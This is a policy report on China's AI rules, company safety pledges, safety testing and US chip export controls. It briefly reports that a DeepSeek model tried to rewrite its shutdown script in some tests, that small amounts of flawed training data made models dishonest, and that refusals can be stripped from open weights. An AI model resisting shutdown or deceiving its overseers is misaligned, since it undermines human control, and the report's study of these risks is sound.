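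Chinese regulators have written binding rules for AI since 2022, earlier than most governments. The first covered recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see on apps such as Douyin, and the next covered deepfakes. Singer and Sheehan found that these rules had some practical effect, such as platforms adding a switch that lets users turn off personalised recommendations. Other provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The lasting result was a mandatory register of algorithms, which regulators later adapted for chatbots.

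The most important rule for frontier companies is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, companies need approval before they launch such a service.

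A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the assessment. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions and samples its model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. It also tests whether the model refuses forbidden questions and whether it refuses too many harmless ones. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. Because the test mostly measures what a model says about politics, a model could pass and still be able to help someone build a weapon or evade its operators. CAC teams also audit companies, focusing heavily on politically sensitive questions.

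This procedure has delayed products. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had cleared it. The process then sped up, and companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. But the measures exempt research and development that does not serve the Chinese public, so a company can train a more powerful model while it waits, and the filing procedure does not limit the model's capabilities. Singer and Sheehan's history, which covers 2017 to mid-2025, contains no case of a regulator halting a training run. It does include a possible delay to DeepSeek's R2 model, but the suspected cause was a shortage of chips.

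The Chinese document closest to Western ideas of frontier safety is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force. A standards committee linked to the CAC published it in September 2024. The first version listed the risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Experts working for the regulator had therefore described loss of control in print nearly two years before Xi raised it in Shanghai. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and divided risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and secondary effects on society.

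That division may explain some of Xi's wording in July 2026. Arcesati suggests that his reference to "inherent" risks could mean he worries about flaws in the design of models. The simpler explanation is that his speechwriters borrowed the framework's categories. If they did, the phrase is weaker evidence of Xi's private fears, but it does show that the technical experts' vocabulary had reached him. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

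China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are tasks for the state, so the article gives developers no new duty before they train or release a model. It does give regulators a stronger legal basis for imposing one later.

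| Rule | Does it bind companies? | What a company must do | Effect on model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and deepfake rules, 2022–23 | Yes | Register algorithms, label synthetic media | Changed features of apps |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes, for public services | Assess content risks and file before launch | Delayed public launches, left training alone |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | No | Nothing | None required |
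| Labelling measures, 2025 | Yes | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in metadata | None required |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, in force 2026 | Yes, but its AI article addresses the state | Nothing new for frontier models | None required |

A limit on open-weight models would be a much bigger step, but as of July 2026 it had appeared only in press reports. Schaefer read Xi's praise of open source as a sign that China was not ready to give it up, but she expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can put out. Lu wrote at the same time that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models on which other products run. The CAC issued an initiative on AI agents around the time of the conference, but it concerned global governance and had a section on respecting different countries' approaches. Chen's call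 in September for specific laws on AI development suggests that the main legislation was still not in place then.

### The crackdown, and why it ended

Beijing has the power to restrain its technology companies. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. They also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some firms. The government also destroyed much of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

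China does sometimes sacrifice commercial success for other aims, as it did in this crackdown. But the aim was to assert the Party's authority over rich and influential companies, and no foreign government had offered anything in exchange, so the crackdown is not evidence that China would reciprocate Western restraint.

Singer and Sheehan attribute the timing to two conditions. The economy was strong, with growth of 8.4% in 2021, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, such as facial recognition. Strict rules therefore seemed a burden China could bear. Neither condition held by late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind, and Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. The economy grew by only about 3% that year, and by June 2023 youth unemployment was above 20%.

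The generative AI measures show the change in mood. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output, a standard that no language model could meet. Scholars published objections and Baidu lobbied quietly. In July the CAC issued a softer version, which reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed it second, after the CAC, and in the Chinese bureaucracy the order of signatures shows who has influence. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, summed up the reasoning in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

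Singer and Sheehan infer from this history that China's leaders generally tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to promote growth when they feel vulnerable. If this pattern holds, a Western slowdown that let China catch up might lead Beijing to regulate its companies more strictly, even if China also exploited the slowdown to get ahead, as American officials assume it would. The stricter rules would stem from Beijing's own confidence, so they would not be reciprocity. China would be least likely to restrain its companies when it felt itself falling behind, so pressing ahead in the West would also affect Chinese rules.

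The pattern's obvious weakness is that it rests on only a few periods. Until 2025, economic growth and technological confidence rose and fell together, so nobody can tell which of them drove policy. After the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, confidence returned but the economy stayed weak.

Beijing then moved to protect DeepSeek. Provincial authorities reportedly began screening its investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees handed in their passports because they might know state secrets. Officials also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These controls are tight, but they look much more like protection of a strategic industry than an attempt to slow it down.

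### Real limits, or diplomacy and political control?

The argument for expecting real limits begins with China's existing institutions. The CAC reviews models before public launch and has several years' experience of dealing with AI companies. It could turn its content test into a frontier safety test without a new kind of power, though it would need new questions and people able to judge the answers. The framework already describes the dangers. Xi has now endorsed the concern in public, and Chinese ministries use a leader's phrases to judge what they may work on. Singer and Sheehan also point out that the Party's habits changed after 2022. Until then, "AI safety" in China largely meant controlling content, but senior academics close to the government have since begun to speak about catastrophic risk.

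In February 2026 the Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said it would be better to slow the pace a little and build solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. China Daily ran the English version under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own (*Superintelligence development* (2026)). By September, though, Beijing was rejecting American calls to slow development in the same days that Chen published his warnings (Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026)).

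Sceptics have the stronger evidence on China's conduct. The binding rules focus on information, and Chen's list begins with political security. The language about human control helps China present itself as the responsible power to countries that have no frontier companies. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, argues that the Party treats advanced AI as a tool for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. On that view, safety rules are another way for the Party to control companies.

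But Chinese leaders can want political control and also fear a runaway system. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI causing chaos across the country could threaten the Party's rule, which gives the leadership a selfish reason to take loss of control seriously. It adds that Beijing probably thinks it has its own labs under control and is more worried about an American company releasing a model too hastily. If this guess is right, growing alarm in Beijing would lead first to demands on Washington and only later to limits on Chinese companies, perhaps as a concession in an agreement.

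The statements are modest evidence that China's leaders have begun to take loss of control seriously, and very weak evidence that they would reciprocate Western restraint. A strict Chinese law on frontier models would at least make reciprocity easier, since a government that already holds models back for testing gives up little by promising another government that it will keep doing so.

A rule on open-weight models, if one comes, may be the first serious test. Arcesati notes that the discussion could reflect worry about unsafe models or about foreigners getting Chinese technology. The details of a rule would help distinguish these motives. A rule that restricted only foreign access to the weights would look like an export control. A rule that required companies to test models for cyberattack skills or resistance to shutdown, and to withhold those that failed, even from Chinese users, would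 be hard to explain as either diplomacy or censorship.

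## Safety commitments and safety research at Chinese AI companies and institutes

Chinese law still largely leaves developers to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan told an interviewer that frontier AI regulation in China doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang said the regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. By late October 2026 Beijing had introduced new AI export controls, but Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on catastrophic AI risks, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that these were "not the end of open weight". So it matters what the companies themselves have promised and whether they have kept those promises.

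### The December 2024 commitments

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, announced the commitments. Singer compared them with the pledge companies made in Seoul seven months earlier and found similar promises, sometimes in identical words.

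| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models for severe threats | Red-team models for severe threats |
| Organisation | Set up safety and risk teams | Set up internal structures for safety |
| Openness | Disclose capabilities and limitations | The same, and publish a safety framework |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed security duties | Less detailed |
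| Open-source models | A specific clause on safety measures | No specific clause |
| Research | Study the risks, apply AI to global problems | The same |
| Intolerable risk | No red lines | Each company defines its own thresholds |
| If a model crosses the line | No duty to stop | Do not develop or deploy it |

The last two rows matter most for restraint, because a company could keep all of its Chinese safety commitments, find in testing that its model helps people make weapons, disclose this and still release the model.

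The ministry's involvement might still give the text more weight than a Western industry pledge. Singer points out that the same alliance drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens with this text, testing for severe threats would become a legal duty, though Zhang's description suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

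In July 2025 CAICT and several partners released a successor, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. It added clauses on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice.

### Z.ai delays a model by two weeks

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul pledge at the summit itself. Its founder, Tang Jie, has argued against restricting access to frontier models. He said in July 2026, while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, that AI security comes from openness and not from barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

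A month later, on 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected security partners got access first, while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its controls. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release of weights (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

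This was restraint as defined here, since Z.ai released the model later than it could have, but the sacrifice was small. Z.ai had also deliberately created the danger by training the model on cyber tasks. After the two weeks, the company published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, a restriction that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as permanent. Z.ai had added filters for risky requests and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and, soon afterwards, the refusals.

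Z.ai's own staff helped to document this weakness in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to releasing open-weight models that the company and Concordia AI published in November 2026. The guide warns that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. It therefore advises developers to judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do after further training. It also advises them to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than one that stays on the developer's servers.

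The guide sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models in full, should release yellow models in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of red models. To place a model, developers weigh its capabilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

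The guide leaves loss of control out of its analysis because it found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. That is debatable because, as the guide itself stresses, nobody can recall open weights, whereas a company can at least try to shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers.

The guide only partly fulfils Z.ai's Seoul promise, because it is advice to developers in general and does not commit the company to any threshold of its own.

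### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with models already available and assigns the new model to one of three tiers.

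| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same approval, plus a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

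DeepSeek can pause a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability if the risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). It assesses online services separately, so a model approved for its own website is not automatically approved for download.

Under its policy, DeepSeek tests models intended for download without the filters that protect its online service, since people who download a model get it without them. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them (ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)).

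Because DeepSeek's tiers depend on what competitors have released, Western restraint would automatically tighten its rules on publishing weights. If Western companies withheld their strongest new models for a year, DeepSeek's next model would be compared with older ones and would be more likely to land in L3, which has the strictest conditions. If they kept releasing stronger models, the same DeepSeek model might only reach L2. DeepSeek probably didn't intend this. Companies usually make such comparisons because a model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available. The effect would also be limited to publication, because DeepSeek could still train the model and offer it online if it passed the separate assessment.

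The policy may owe more to European law than to American restraint. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the term "systemic risk", names nearly the same four dangers, and requires even some providers of open models to test them. DeepSeek may want to keep its access to the European market, in which case Western regulation influenced the company through its commercial interests, without any Western slowdown.

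The L3 rule could also have a commercial motive. A company that wants to charge for its best model has good reason not to give it away, and safety is a respectable explanation. Outsiders will struggle to tell which motive is behind the rule because the company does not share its record of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management, product, legal, security and other teams, and invites external experts only when it sees a need. 刘 also doubts that companies will enforce their own rules strictly when safety conflicts with profit.

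Other developers have taken smaller steps. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Moonshot had curbed the cyber-offence abilities of its Kimi models and that ByteDance had created a safety department.

### What independent graders found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison with Western companies, though its evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's policy. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded nine companies against an absolute standard in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

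| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | C- | F |
| **Z.ai** | 0.88 (D-) | C- | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F |
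| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies scored well below the three American leaders, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored above xAI and France's Mistral. DeepSeek fell from a D in the previous edition. The index rewards disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little gets a lower score. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

None of the three companies had published a full safety framework by June. The reviewers thought the companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership, and called it "complete passivity" to leave existential safety entirely to government guidance. That criticism is fair, and it also matters for reciprocity. A company that waits for government instructions is unlikely to slow down because Anthropic does, but would probably do so if Beijing ordered it to.

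According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese company deciding whether to match Western restraint would therefore have a less definite promise to consider than it had in 2024.

### The Shanghai framework and its tests

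The red lines in DeepSeek's policy draw on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute. They published the first version in 2025 and the second in July 2026. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. The second version sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

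The laboratory has tested models under the framework since 2025. In the first round, it examined seven kinds of risk and found no model beyond a red line (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). No model reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone.

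*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) followed in February 2026 with a more detailed round of tests on 13 models. Eight were Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

To test hacking, the researchers put AI agents in a sealed computer environment and asked them to find hidden text by breaking in. The agents solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. The researchers also expanded a test of complete, unaided attacks to 32 simulated environments.

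In another experiment, mixing 1–5% flawed data into a model's training data was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. Safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against bad habits it picked up while working. A training method against manipulation worked better, reducing by up to 62% how far one model could shift another's opinions.

The reassuring results on hacking are already out of date. The team tested models available by the end of January, and in August Axios described GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at hacking as American AI. Concordia AI, which separately monitors frontier models, found in its spring report that safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In its August update, it found that risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

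So Chinese researchers can produce and publish unwelcome findings about Chinese models. That makes the work more than public relations, though publishing a finding doesn't oblige a company to act on it.

### How many people work on this

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the preceding six months. They covered subjects such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge and testing it for power-seeking, and a substantial portion came from 11 research groups. That rate amounts to about 180 papers a year, compared with the tens of thousands of AI papers Chinese researchers were publishing annually. The count depends on what Concordia AI classifies as frontier safety and predates most of the activity described above, so it is most useful as a baseline from when the field was small and new.

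State institutions have since begun working on AI safety too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body created a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institution extended its benchmark to frontier risks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, developed another benchmark, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

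Not all of these researchers share their Western colleagues' priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank's own tests had found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. An adviser who accepted both findings would recommend better filters well before slower development.

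China has no single equivalent of the British or American government institutes that test frontier models. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). Its Chinese name translates more modestly as "research network" and puts "development" before "safety". The association, whose members include CAICT, hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which four Turing Award winners attended.

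Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the association launched in a year when China was investing heavily in AI and had begun to discuss catastrophic risk more concretely. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asked whether the association was a serious national commitment or mostly talk. An official institute with the power to delay a model release would settle the question, but the association is a network that convenes researchers and lacks that power.

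### Scientists who agree across the border

Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about any of these abilities. In Shanghai in July 2025, scientists from both sides again called for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

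The collaboration has since moved on to research plans. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) drafted after a meeting in May 2026, sets out shared priorities. Five of the fourteen people who steered the document work at Chinese organisations, including Yao and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. All fourteen took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers or the Chinese government.

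It could still make a deal easier to write. Negotiators who wanted to ban models that copy themselves could use a definition that prominent scientists in both countries have accepted, and a Chinese laboratory already tests models for this ability.

### Would a racer do the same?

This work is better evidence of whether China could reciprocate than of whether it wants to. If Beijing decided to match a Western rule on testing, it would now have people who can run the tests and companies that have said publicly how they would respond to a bad result, whereas in 2023 it would have had to start almost from nothing.

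But a country determined to reach AGI first would want much of the same research. Its companies need agents that follow instructions and don't cheat on their tasks, or customers won't trust them. Its government would want to know which models could break into Chinese banks, and perhaps into foreign ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory bases its tests on its researchers' "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should advance together, like a line rising at 45 degrees. In ordinary times this idea supports continued development, but taken literally it would also require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind. Concordia AI's findings on loss of control suggest that safety has fallen behind.

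This evidence is also easy to count more than once, because the sources are linked through Concordia AI. Concordia co-wrote the Shanghai framework and the guide with Z.ai, and it produced the count of papers. Its head, Brian Tse, helped to steer the Singapore priorities, and DeepSeek's policy borrows categories from the Shanghai framework. Together, these documents should raise the odds of reciprocity only a little more than one of them would, as with a run of similar declarations.

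The delay of GLM-5.3 is better evidence than the documents because Z.ai gave up time, though only two weeks. But both the delay and DeepSeek's conditions concern the release of finished models. The guide from Z.ai and Concordia AI mentions limits on development for red-zone models, but its instructions for that zone cover only suspending the release. 刘 reports that Anthropic, by contrast, has postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safety work. To match that, a Chinese company would have to leave expensive chips idle or use them for something else.

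## Export controls and China's shortage of computing power

Chinese AI companies have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. The US has worked for four years to maintain this gap through export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The shortage limits how much China could gain if the West slowed down alone. It may also affect Beijing's view of a joint slowdown, though people who agree on the chip figures draw opposite conclusions about how.

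### Four years of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export controls. It has changed direction several times, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has repeatedly made weaker versions for China that met the limits at the time. Most of the steps below appear in the American research group Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), or in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

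| Date | Step | What it closed or reopened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance limits on chips for China | Closed off Nvidia's best chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | Closed off the versions Nvidia had made for China |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, Nvidia's next version | Closed off the replacement |
| May 2025 | Washington drops plans for worldwide chip licensing | Left countries such as Malaysia free to buy |
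| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction | Reopened sales, until Beijing restricted imports |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the H200 | Reopened a much stronger chip, under licence |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Closes off large-scale rental |

The H20 episode shows that part of the shortage is China's own choice. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth of the chip before April 2025, yet when Washington let sales resume, Beijing held back purchases. A government that expected AGI within a year or two would have had good reason to take every chip on offer. But the H20 was a weak chip, and better ones were available on the black market, so the refusal may have harmed China less than it seems.

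The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the US government's measure. Licences come with conditions, including that exports to China must not reduce the supply available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

Until November 2026, the controls mostly restricted where chips could be physically sent. It was generally legal for a data centre in Malaysia to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet, because the chips never entered China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies used this route.

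The rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point for AI chips, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres, because BIS adds the sites together.

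BIS also required licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightened its limits on foreign factories making advanced chips for designers it has not approved. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Much of the rule's effect is therefore still to come.

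### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI has measured China's share of the world's AI computing power in two ways, and one result is about twice the other. The larger figure comes from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so analysts can track shipments from there and add an estimate of China's own production. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are less powerful on average.

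The smaller figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a falling share and smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. This count leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points by Epoch AI's central estimate and bring the two figures fairly close together.

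Neither figure covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, tries to include them in its December 2026 study *Recursive Self-Denial*, which compares computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms and puts the American advantage at roughly six to one. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and estimates of ten to one are also common. On any of these estimates, a Chinese developer has to reach the frontier with a small fraction of the chips.

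Chinese companies would still be at a disadvantage if the controls were lifted, because they also have less money. The researcher Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that both export controls and limited capital hold back Chinese labs. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

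### Domestic, smuggled and rented chips

Huawei makes the most important Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory, since AI chips need fast memory that China struggles to make. The share could fall even if Huawei doubled its output. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, also identifies memory as the bottleneck and estimates that Huawei can make at most 250,000 to 300,000 of its current leading chips in 2026. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

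Smuggling is harder to measure because the people who know the numbers have strong reasons to hide them. Epoch AI estimated it from both ends of the trade. At the export end, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of that total. The researchers reduced the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

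The market method, applied at the Chinese end, multiplied the number of black-market sellers that journalists had found by the volume each seemed to handle. It gave a central estimate of about 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the export method. The combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, more than half of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

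The overlap between the methods is reassuring, but the detection rate is still a guess, and it accounts for much of the range. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of over $3 billion.

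The evidence on rental consists mostly of individual deals. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late-November rental prices, that sum would pay for roughly 2,400 top Nvidia chips for a year, well above the new threshold. Rental prices for these chips fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, and data centre operators in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both suggest that Chinese companies had been renting a lot of chips, though prices may also have fallen for other reasons.

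Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company expects this interval to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The forecast covers one company's worst case, and a company that wants Washington to relent has some reason to stress the damage. Still, Moonshot had just given up a large deal, so it clearly took the rule seriously.

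Z.ai is in a similar position. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If a Western pause had begun in November, observers could easily have mistaken a delay like this for reciprocity.

### How far behind the models are

Analysts usually measure the lag with benchmarks. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and look up when an American model first reached it. This works reasonably well for mathematics or coding, but it misses skills the tests don't cover and any model that an American company has built but not released.

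| Estimate | Date | Lag of the best Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Chan | April 2026 | Several months or more |
| Dan Wang | 12 November 2026 | Six to nine months |
| Michael Parekh, technology commentator | 29 November 2026 | Nine months, up from three to six |

Parekh (2026) gives his figures in *AI*, an instalment of his newsletter, and attributes the change to Washington and the American labs, which acted in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. That would be a very fast effect for a rule with a 90-day grace period. Six months is still a reasonable round number for calculations, though nine is also plausible.

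China has about a tenth of the world's computing power, yet, surprisingly, it has stayed within months of companies that have many times more. People disagree about how it has managed this.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and uses its answers as training examples. This avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced the stronger model, so distillation could partly make up for a lack of chips.

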